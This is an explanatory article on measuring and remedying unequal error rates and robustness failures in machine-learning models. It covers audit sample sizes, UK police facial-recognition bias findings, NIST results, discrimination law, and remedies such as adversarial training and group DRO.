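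The hospital can estimate a group's new base rate before it knows who is ill, if it assumes that the model's true and false positive rates are still 80% and 10%. If positive predictions in the group rise to 38%, the implied base rate is (38 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 40%. But positive predictions would also reach 38% if the base rate stayed at 20% and the false positive rate rose to 27.5%. The hospital has to examine some patients to find out which has happened.

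A change in the mix of groups can change a model's overall results even when the results for each group stay the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes positive predictions for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%. The largest possible change in the overall rate equals the demographic parity gap. Likewise, if group B grew from 5% to 20% of the lender's applicants, overall accuracy under attack would fall from 89.1% to 85.5%, even if accuracy within each group stayed the same.

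### How many people a test needs

A gap between two groups may be due to chance, particularly when one group is small. Suppose the model's true error rates are 5% in one group and 8% in the other. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference between groups that are in fact equal. With the usual approximation, the number of people needed in each group is

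n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The lender receives 500 applications a month from group B, so collecting enough of them will take just over two months.

The required number of people rises steeply as the gap between groups shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% takes about 8,150 people in each group. In the loan example, where the shares of predictions overturned were 5% and 30%, about 33 per group are enough. Finding no gap in a small sample therefore doesn't rule out a moderate failure, though a severe one would probably show up.

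More data from group A has limited benefit. If the lender tests 19 applications from group A for each one from group B, and group B has the higher error rate, it needs about 660 applications from group B instead of 1,055. No amount of data from group A would reduce the number needed from group B below about 640.

Estimating true and false positive rates takes more people than estimating accuracy, because each rate uses only part of the group. To tell a false positive rate of 5% from one of 8%, the lender needs 1,055 people who will default in each group. If a fifth of group B's applicants default, that means 5,275 applications, or more than ten months' worth.

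A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two groups have equal error rates. With 300 people in each group and observed error rates of 5% and 8%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 7 points. A report should include this interval, since a reader who sees only "no significant difference" might rule out a 7-point gap.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) shows how much fairness measures can vary from sample to sample. The study used eight datasets, including one of home equity credit applications. In one experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 records, trained a model on them, calculated its fairness measures, and repeated the process 10,000 times. In another, they trained a single model and redrew only the 1,000 records used to measure its fairness, so any variation came from the measurement. The measures varied widely, including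 on the credit data.

If a sample has 500 people from each of two groups, and the model's true rate of positive predictions is 50% for both, the measured demographic parity gap will typically fall within 6 points of zero in either direction. The equal opportunity gap uses only actual positives, so if they make up half of each group, the range widens to about 9 points either way.

Ehyaei and colleagues propose reporting the worst gap that could arise if the data shifted by a limited distance. In the version where each person's record can move by at most δ, this worst gap is no larger than

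measured gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (smaller group's share of the people compared)

Suppose 1% of the lender's applicants are within δ of the boundary. In the worst case, they all belong to group B and make up 20% of it, so the limit is 20 points above the measured gap. If the groups were the same size, the limit would be only 2 points above the measured gap.

For 10,000 models trained on samples of the credit data, this kind of worst-case estimate typically exceeded the true gap, as a cautious estimate should. But the method holds each person's group and outcome fixed, so it does not cover a change in base rates, the change that shifts the demographic parity gap.

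### Intersections and multiple comparisons

Equal results when each attribute is tested separately can hide gaps between people with different combinations of attributes. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% for women in group A and men in group B, and 8% for men in group A and women in group B. If the four subgroups are the same size, the error rate is 5% for each group and for each sex.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two sexes and four age bands would divide group B's 500 monthly applications into eight cells of about 62. Collecting 1,055 applications in each cell would take 17 months, by which time the lender may have replaced the model. A better approach is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on knowledge of the product and past complaints, and combine several months of data for those. For the other cells, the tester can publish the counts and intervals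 and state that the cells are too small to judge.

For more than two groups, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reports the largest gap between any pair and keeps its sign to show which group the model favours. The largest gap is a useful summary, but sampling error alone can produce one even when the model performs equally well for every group. If eight groups of 500 people all have a true error rate of 5%, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 2.8 percentage points on average.

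Eight groups also make 28 pairs. If a tester checks each pair at the 5% level, between one and two pairs will appear to differ by chance, on average. The Bonferroni correction, which Dooley applied to the face detection results, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.18% for 28 pairs. Detecting the difference between 5% and 8% then takes about 2,100 people in each group instead of 1,055. A tester who decides beforehand to compare only groups A and B does not need the correction.

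### When nobody recorded the group

All these measures require the tester to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't record this information. Ehyaei and colleagues study classifiers that do not receive the protected attribute, partly because European data protection and American employment law can restrict its use, but their audit still requires the attribute. An organisation that leaves the attribute out of its model therefore still needs to collect it for testing, where the law allows, and to store it separately from the data used for decisions.

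Some testers infer people's groups from their names or addresses. Suppose such a method labels 500 of the lender's applicants as group B, but only 350 of them belong to it, and the other 150 members of group B are among the 9,500 applicants labeled as group A. The attack that overturns 5% of the correct predictions for group A and 30% of those for group B would then appear to overturn 5.4% and 22.5%, shrinking the measured gap from 25 percentage points to 17.

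This calculation assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes. If the loan model also uses addresses, the people whom the method recognises as group B may be the ones the model handles worst, which could make the measured gap larger than the true one. A lender can check by asking a random sample of applicants to state their group, then comparing the inferred labels and the model's errors with their answers.

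People who decline to state their group can also distort the result. Suppose 300 of group B's 500 applicants state their group and the model is wrong about 15 of them, or 5%. If it is wrong about 40 of the 200 who declined, the true error rate for group B is 11%. The lender can't calculate that figure, because it doesn't know which of the people who declined belong to group B. It can at least compare the model's error rate for everyone who declined with its error rate for everyone who answered, and publish both along with the share of applicants who declined.

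## How robustness failures lead to unequal outcomes

A difference in robustness between groups harms people only when it affects decisions about them. Several steps separate a changed input from harm to a person, and each can weaken or strengthen the effect.

### From a changed record to a refused loan

Suppose group B supplied few of the lender's training examples. The model has learned little about which details predict repayment in that group, so it gives most members scores near the middle of the range. Reliable borrowers in group A score 3.29 points above the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Those in group B score 1.645 points above it, with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers in each group, and an ordinary test shows no difference between the groups.

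Then the credit bureau starts counting a payment as missed after 15 days instead of 30, which lowers every score by 0.8. The model now refuses 10.7% of reliable borrowers in group A and 19.9% in group B. This is robustness bias without an attacker, since the bureau changed everyone's record in the same way.

Clerks review the refusals. Suppose they reverse half of the wrong ones in group A but only 30% in group B, because they recognise fewer of group B's employers. About 53 of every 1,000 reliable borrowers in group A are still refused, compared with about 139 of every 1,000 in group B. The review helps both groups, but the ratio of group B's wrong-refusal rate to group A's rises from 1.9 to 2.6.

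| Step | What could stop the harm there |
|---|---|
| The model has few or poor examples of a group | The same details predict the outcome in every group, so data from one teaches the model about the other |
| The group's scores lie near the threshold | The change affects fields that matter little to those scores |
| The model makes more errors | The errors favour the group, as when a change raises its scores |
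| Someone acts on the output | The lender uses the score only to decide which applications to read first |
| A person checks the output | The clerk has evidence that the model did not use, such as a call to the employer |
| The decision has a consequence | The applicant can appeal, or borrow elsewhere on similar terms |

### Face searches of the Police National Database

Public evidence on most of these steps is available for a British police system. Police across the UK can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people who have been held at police stations. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each stored photograph a similarity score and lists those above a threshold as possible matches.

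The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 police photographs. The police photographs were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. In a further 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false alarm.

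With no threshold, the software put the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A tester who stopped there would have found an almost perfect system with no difference between groups. The differences appeared when the person was missing from the database and the software should have returned nobody. This table converts the laboratory's false positive identification rates, the shares of such searches that produced a false alarm, into numbers per 1,000 searches:

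| False alarms per 1,000 searches for people not in the database | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |
| White people | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian people | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black people | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |

This failure came from a changed operating setting, not from an attack or altered photographs. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 made a weaker resemblance count as a match, and strangers' faces reached the lower threshold far more often in searches for Black women than in searches for white people.

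Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This ratio comes from rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. But the 82 white women in the test account for roughly 800 of the searches, so 0.1% represents about one false positive. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly, and the true ratio could be nearer ten. The difference between the two rates is well established, since the rate for Black women has a standard error of only 2.6 percentage points.

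The ratio is also a misleading measure of how the disparity changes as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.70, the software raised 716 false alarms per 1,000 searches for Black women and 149 for white women. The ratio fell to about five, but the difference grew from 98 false alarms per 1,000 searches to 567.

A high threshold also produced unequal results. At 0.90, the software raised no false alarms, but it found only 86.9% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of the white volunteers and 97.9% of the Asian volunteers. Missed matches can matter too, for instance when police are trying to identify a missing person.

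### Who a false match affects

A false match directly harms the person whose stored photograph appears in the results and who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the searched picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the demographic mix of the people police search for affects who is wrongly listed.

The National Physical Laboratory calculated which groups the false candidates would come from if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. Black women would make up 1% of the people searched for but, at a threshold of 0.70, 9% of the top-ranked false candidates. White men would make up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those false candidates. These figures assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.

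The test's false alarm rates also do not apply directly to the real database, which is about a hundred times larger. Each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If every 180,000 photographs carried an independent 2.7% chance of a false alarm, about 94% of searches in a database 100 times that size would produce at least one. The true figure would be lower because some faces resemble many others, so the chances are not independent. The test pictures were also clearer than many of the images police search with, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

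### The threshold police raised and lowered again

According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises the later inspection, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

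The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many offenders police would have missed, because some of the lost matches were false. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in 100 correct matches. Real searches may have lost a larger share of them because security-camera images produce lower scores, or the higher threshold may mostly have removed wrong candidates. Police could have found out by recording whether each candidate proved to be the right person, but they had evidence only of the drop in leads.

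The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office also acknowledges that at this setting the software is more likely, "in a limited set of circumstances", to wrongly list people from some groups.

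The public learned of the bias more than a year after ministers did. Home Office ministers first heard about it in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hanson, *Biometrics*, 2025). The Home Office published the report that December. The ICO, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

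### Whether people catch the errors

The official defence relies on human checks. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office says the algorithm makes no decisions.

Such checks can prevent a great deal of harm, but they are difficult for operators because the software has already selected the faces that look most alike. A check that works equally well for everyone leaves the relative difference unchanged. If operators rejected 90% of false candidates in every group, false alarms per 1,000 searches would fall from 99 to about 10 for Black women and from 0.4 to 0.04 for white people. Removing the inequality would require a check that made almost no mistakes, or one that worked better for the groups with more false alarms.

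In March and April 2026 the police inspectorate visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency to see how the checks worked in practice, and it published its report that November. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further inquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, relaying a report in the Guardian, adds that blurred pictures and pictures with several faces made results less reliable. Blur is a change in the input, but no published figures show whether it affects some groups more than others.

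A Home Office survey also found that about a third of officers wrongly thought a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the previous year. Biometric Update reports that 779 database users answered, 13% of those eligible, so the percentages may not be typical of all users. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. The audit figures, which do not depend on who chose to answer the survey, show that 22 forces sent in an incomplete return or none at all, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

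The last step, from a false match to a wrongful arrest, is unproven. Council documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches. A year later, the inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any. Because the records are poor, this is weak evidence that no such arrests happened. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, describes two earlier arrests as wrongful, one of a man held for nine hours and one of a roofer taken to court, but does not say which system the police used in either case.

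In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate HMICFRS accepted that police had taken steps against bias but called for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests, and made 16 recommendations. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the police chiefs' council, replied that work was already under way in the areas the recommendations covered, including training, oversight and performance monitoring. She repeated that matches are leads and that investigators must carry out further checks.

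### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. In December 2025 it planned an operational test for early 2026. By November 2026 it expected police forces to be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027, according to its announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which describes the algorithm as "without bias".

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test results states that the algorithm is highly accurate at some settings, with no significant variation between groups. The old software also had a setting with no false alarms for anyone, and police abandoned a high threshold because it gave them too few leads. Idemia's algorithm may well keep more correct matches at its equitable settings, which would remove much of the pressure to lower the threshold. But the Home Office lets the police change the setting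 later as a matter of operational policy, so a good test result will protect people only if someone repeats the group comparison before each change.

### Face recognition in NIST's September 2026 results

Unequal errors are common in other face recognition products. NIST regularly tests algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, as an automatic passport gate does. This is easier than searching millions of photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* analyses the results NIST released on 1 September 2026.

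The analysis sets each algorithm to accept 3 in every 10,000 pairs of different people by mistake, then compares groups. West Africans were the most affected regional group for 97.3% of the algorithms, women were the more affected sex for 98.8%, and people aged 65 to 99 were the most affected age group for 98.2%. A Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group fares equally, summarises the differences for each algorithm. The median was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25, so some developers have reduced the inequality much more than others.

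High overall accuracy did not guarantee a low coefficient. The company Innovatrics tied for first place at matching police photographs, with an error rate of 0.20% and a coefficient of 0.55. SenseTime came third at matching photographs from self-service kiosks with photographs taken at borders, but its coefficient was 0.73.

Image conditions strongly affected accuracy. The best algorithms made errors on 0.06% of comparisons between two visa photographs. On the kiosk pictures, where lighting, pose and camera angle vary, the best algorithm had an error rate of 0.53% and the next best had rates of 3.7% to 4%. The published analysis does not break these rates down by group, so it does not show whether poor pictures widen the gaps between groups or raise every group's errors alike. Dooley's audit of noisy photographs examined that question for the simpler task of finding a face in a picture.

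A validator also cannot assume that the groups vulnerable in one system will be vulnerable in another. Older people were the most affected age group in NIST's results, but the oldest group in the police test, aged 42 to 76, had the fewest false alarms. The two tests used different age bands, algorithms and tasks.

### Patient messages and medical images

Medical models can fail to be robust to a patient's writing style. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) tested language models that read patients' messages and recommended next steps. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the wording hesitant or dramatic, and removed or swapped references to gender, without changing the medical facts.

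The altered messages made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men, and differences remained when the researchers removed the references to gender. A patient who writes hesitantly or makes many typing errors could therefore receive worse advice than one with the same symptoms who writes fluently. People writing in a second language are an obvious group to test.

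Some of the gender difference may already have existed with the original messages, so a hospital should compare how much performance drops for each group when the messages are altered. The study measured recommendations, not patient outcomes, and a nurse who read the original message might correct the advice.

Moving a model to a new hospital can also bring back performance gaps between demographic groups that developers thought they had closed. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models that detect disease in chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, and found that they used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Correcting this reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models with the smallest gaps there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Results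 for each group at a developer's own hospitals are therefore weak evidence about results at any other hospital, much as overall accuracy was for Epic's sepsis model.

### When unequal error becomes unlawful

Under discrimination law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, liability depends on why people were treated differently, or on whether a rule put a protected group at a disadvantage without good enough reason. A difference in error rates does not by itself break these laws.

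Differential treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. American lawyers call it disparate treatment, and British and European lawyers call it direct discrimination. The lender would be doing this if it subtracted points from every applicant in group B because of their ethnicity, and good overall accuracy would be no defence. A lender could face the same accusation if it gave each group its own threshold to correct an unequal error rate.

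Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, involves a rule that is the same for everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. Most robustness failures belong here if they are unlawful at all, including the effect of the credit bureau's new definition on group B. Whoever uses the rule can still justify it. In American employment law, the argument has three stages:

1. The people affected show that a particular practice causes a disparity.
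2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The people affected can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same need and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Under British law, the rule must be a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU directives require the means to be appropriate and necessary. Robustness tests provide evidence on all these points. If the lender's tests had shown that another model withstood the bureau's change equally well in both groups and predicted defaults just as accurately, the lender would find it hard to justify keeping the old one.

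### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted guidelines that gave them a quick way to decide which hiring disparities deserved attention. The agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a hiring model selects 30% of applicants from group A and 24% from group B. The ratio is 24 / 30, or 0.80, which just meets the guideline. The employer then adopts a new application form that the model reads less reliably for group B, whose selection rate falls to 21%. The ratio is now 21 / 30, or 0.70, which is below the guideline. An employer that tested the model only on the old form would miss the drop.

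The guideline is a rule of thumb, and the number of people in each group also matters. With 1,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 24% pass the guideline, but a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the true rates were equal. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 30% and 21% fail it, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still amount to adverse impact, and larger ones may not when the numbers are small.

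Selection rates also don't measure whether the people selected were qualified. If a noisy input made the model choose unqualified people from group B in place of qualified ones, the ratio would stay the same while qualified applicants missed out on jobs. The employer needs true and false positive rates to detect this. The guideline concerns employment, so a lender cannot treat a ratio of 0.80 as proof that its loan decisions are lawful.

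### Different legal risks in America and Europe

US federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact as a basis for discrimination claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give it low priority in enforcement, and that December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, which neither step repealed. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact under the federal law on equal access to credit. Because these rules change, a lender has to check which version applied on the date of each decision.

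States have moved in the other direction. California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring and promotion in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A company that follows only federal enforcement priorities could still break state law.

EU protection against discrimination depends on both the characteristic and the activity. Older directives prohibit racial discrimination in access to goods and services, including loans, but prohibit age discrimination mainly in employment. The revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also bars lenders from setting discriminatory conditions for credit on grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and ethnic origin.

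The Public Sector Equality Duty also requires British public bodies to consider equality, whether or not anyone has proved that they discriminated. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A public body that could have tested for such bias therefore has a poor defence if it says it didn't know.

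In the case of the Police National Database, police did know. In *Police*, a minister's written answer, Jones (2025) describes the Home Office as the system's provider and says it commissioned the test so that the forces using the system could assure themselves that they were meeting the duty. That leaves the forces to explain the lower threshold. Catching offenders is a legitimate aim, so an indirect discrimination claim would depend on whether the lower threshold was a proportionate way to pursue it. Judging that would require knowing how many correct identifications police lost by using the higher threshold, which they have not published.

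The government announced in November 2026 that it would make clear in law that police technologies must undergo independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. It also plans a watchdog that could seek an injunction to stop a force using a technology. Until Parliament passes those measures, the existing equality duty and discrimination law apply to whatever threshold the police choose.

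## Choosing a remedy and checking its effect on each group

After the credit bureau's new definition, the lender wrongly refused a larger share of reliable borrowers in group B than in group A. The best remedy for a failure like this depends on its cause:

| Cause | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen few cases from a group | More data from that group | Time, and losses on some of the loans made to gather it |
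| A field is often blank or wrong for a group | Better records | New forms and more checking |
| The model relies on a cue that fails for a group | Training for the worst-off group | Group labels and some average accuracy |
| Someone alters the inputs | Control over the fields, then adversarial training | Computing and clean accuracy |
| Every score has moved by the same amount | A new threshold | More errors of the opposite kind if the diagnosis is wrong |
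| The model is unsure about some cases | Referral to people | Staff time, and delay for applicants |
| Nothing repairs the model for one use | Restricting its use | Slower service, or none, for people left out |

The bureau's change lowered every score by 0.8, so lowering the threshold by 0.8 would bring wrong refusals back to 5% in both groups. Approvals of people who later default would not rise above their earlier level, because those people's scores fell too. But if scores had fallen because a recession made people less able to repay, lowering the threshold would lead to more loans that default. Lowering the threshold only for group B could count as differential treatment.

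More data helps most when a group is small. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Their smallest group was 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. One model was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new photographs from that group than on the training ones, compared with 1 point for the largest group. They use the rule of thumb that this kind of gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the lender would need four times as many loans from group B to halve the gap for that group. Some of those loans should go to people the old model would have refused, because otherwise the lender will learn only about applicants it would already have approved.

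### Sending uncertain cases to people

Suppose clerks decide every application that scores within 1 point of the threshold, and the model decides the rest. With scores as they stood after the bureau's change, reliable borrowers would fare like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused without referral | 10.7% | 19.9% |
| Sent to a clerk | 18.8% | 52.9% |
| Wrongly refused if clerks turn down 10% of those they see | 5.9% | 8.5% |
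| Wrongly refused if clerks turn down 10% in group A and 30% in group B | 5.9% | 19.1% |

Referral helps both groups if the clerks judge both equally well. If they recognise fewer of group B's employers, group B gains almost nothing, and over half of its reliable borrowers still have to wait. The lender should therefore record the clerks' error rates and the waiting times for each group. It also needs enough staff. If a quarter of the 10,000 monthly applications fell within the band and each took 20 minutes, the clerks would spend about 830 hours a month on them.

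Referral can also stop some attacks. In the loan score worked out by hand, a fraudster could raise an application from −0.9 to 0.15, which is close enough to the threshold that the application would still go to a clerk.

The lender could instead restrict what the model does, for example by letting it approve applications but never refuse them. It could also choose not to use the model on applications with many blank fields. Whatever the rule, the lender must still count the applicants it excludes when reporting results, because leaving people out can make a model look better. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, looked more sensitive when researchers left out patients who had no usable score.

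### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning. Madry and colleagues described the standard version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average loss after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

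minimise over θ: the average of max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

The training program repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Run an attack, usually PGD, on each one against the current model.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples, keeping their correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted model.

Danskin's theorem implies that following the gradient at the worst altered input reduces the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't quite hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Madry and colleagues found that the loss still fell consistently.

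The attack in step 2 has to be renewed throughout training. Rivas and Frank also report that a small neural network trained on static altered records had an AUC of 0.91 on clean census data but 0.19 under a mild attack. Under that attack, the same kind of network had an AUC of 0.86 with no defence and 0.90 when trained with renewed attacks.

Renewing the attacks with ten PGD steps raises the number of gradient calculations per update from one to about eleven. A larger network or longer training would add more computation.

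### Why adversarial training can widen gaps

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 photographs with and without PGD attacks, at the standard budget of 8/255. The collection has equal numbers of each class, so rarity can't explain the differences:

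| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for all four classes. But the gain was 65.7 points for cars and 17.3 for cats, and cats lost far more accuracy on clean images.

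One objection is that gaps naturally grow when a model makes more errors of every kind. The clean error for cats was about six times that for cars both before and after. Xu and colleagues answer it with a simple model in which average error hardly changes. Imagine two equally common classes that differ in one measurement. The compact class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the spread-out class, and an attacker can move any case by 0.5. These are the error rates at three thresholds:

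| Threshold | Clean error, compact / spread-out | Error under attack, compact / spread-out | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34, lowest clean error | 4.8% / 12.1% | 12.3% / 17.9% | 15.1% |
| −0.08, lowest error under attack | 2.8% / 14.9% | 7.8% / 21.5% | 14.6% |
| −0.67, equal clean errors | 9.1% / 9.1% | 20.2% / 13.9% | 17.1% |

The attacker pushes every case 0.5 towards the other class, so training against the attack is like training on classes centred on −1.5 and 1.5. Cases from the compact class are now denser near the old threshold than cases from the spread-out class. Moving the threshold towards the spread-out class therefore corrects more errors in the compact class than it adds in the spread-out one. Average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the two classes' error rates grows from about 7 points to 12.

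This answers the objection for the simple model. In the photographs, clean error rose in all four classes above, including the easy ones, so the general loss of accuracy may still explain some of the wider gap there.

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines how robust training affects two classes that are equally spread out. It lowers accuracy by the same amount in both classes when they are equally common, but widens the gap at the expense of the rarer class when they are not. In one example, where the common class is about 7.4 times as frequent, the error on the rare class rises from under 0.1% to 50%, while the error on the common class stays under 0.1%. This is an extreme case, because the attack is strong enough to cancel most of the useful signal. It is still a warning for a lender, because defaulters are usually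 the rarer class.

Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. During training, their method checks each class's error on held-out examples. If a class falls too far behind, the method gives more weight to that class's clean errors and trains the model against larger changes to its images. Clean error in the worst class fell from 33.8% to 26.8%, and its error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%. Average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. Extra weight alone worked less well. When they gave more weight to attacks on "deer", the attacks flipped fewer correct predictions, but the model misclassified more clean images.

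Later papers, including *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), also report smaller gaps, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the results as unsatisfactory. All this work compares classes of images rather than groups of people.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, protects against a different worst case. It looks for parameters that minimise

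the highest, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

The version by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. During training, the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model, weighting each example by its group's weight. Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 0.1, ten rounds at those losses would raise group B's weight to 65%. As the model improves on group B, that group's weight stops rising.

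Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on photographs of celebrities, training models to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by treating signs of being male as evidence of dark hair. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group. Group DRO with the usual settings also scored 41.1% there. A large network can memorise all its training examples, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves group DRO nothing to correct.

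Stopping training early prevented this. Group DRO then reached 88.3% accuracy in the worst group and 91.8% on average, compared with 25.0% and 94.6% for ordinary training stopped early.

A simpler alternative is to give rare groups more weight from the start. After tuning, this method reached 83.3% accuracy in the worst group on the hair task, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%).

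Group DRO added less than 5% to running time in these experiments. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for new cases. For the lender, it would make sense to group loans by both the borrower's group (A or B) and whether the loan was repaid. If group B's repayments are harder to predict from the available fields, the method will keep concentrating on group B and may worsen decisions for group A with little benefit to anyone. It also includes no specific defense against attacks.

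### When equal errors make a model easier to attack

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that a remedy for unequal errors can make a model more vulnerable to attack. They analyse the same kind of two-class model as Xu and colleagues. Giving both classes a clean error of 9.1% requires moving the threshold from −0.34 to −0.67, towards the compact class, which raises average error under attack from 15.1% to 17.1%.

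When the classes are equally common, equal error rates put half of all cases on each side of the threshold. The threshold is then the median, the point with the smallest average distance to all the cases. Tran and colleagues conclude that the fair model leaves cases closer to the boundary, on average, than any other threshold between the two centres. Robust training moves the threshold in the opposite direction from equalizing error rates. The table also shows that, under attack, equalizing error rates lowers the spread-out class's error from 17.9% to 13.9% but raises the compact class's from 12.3% to 20.2%.

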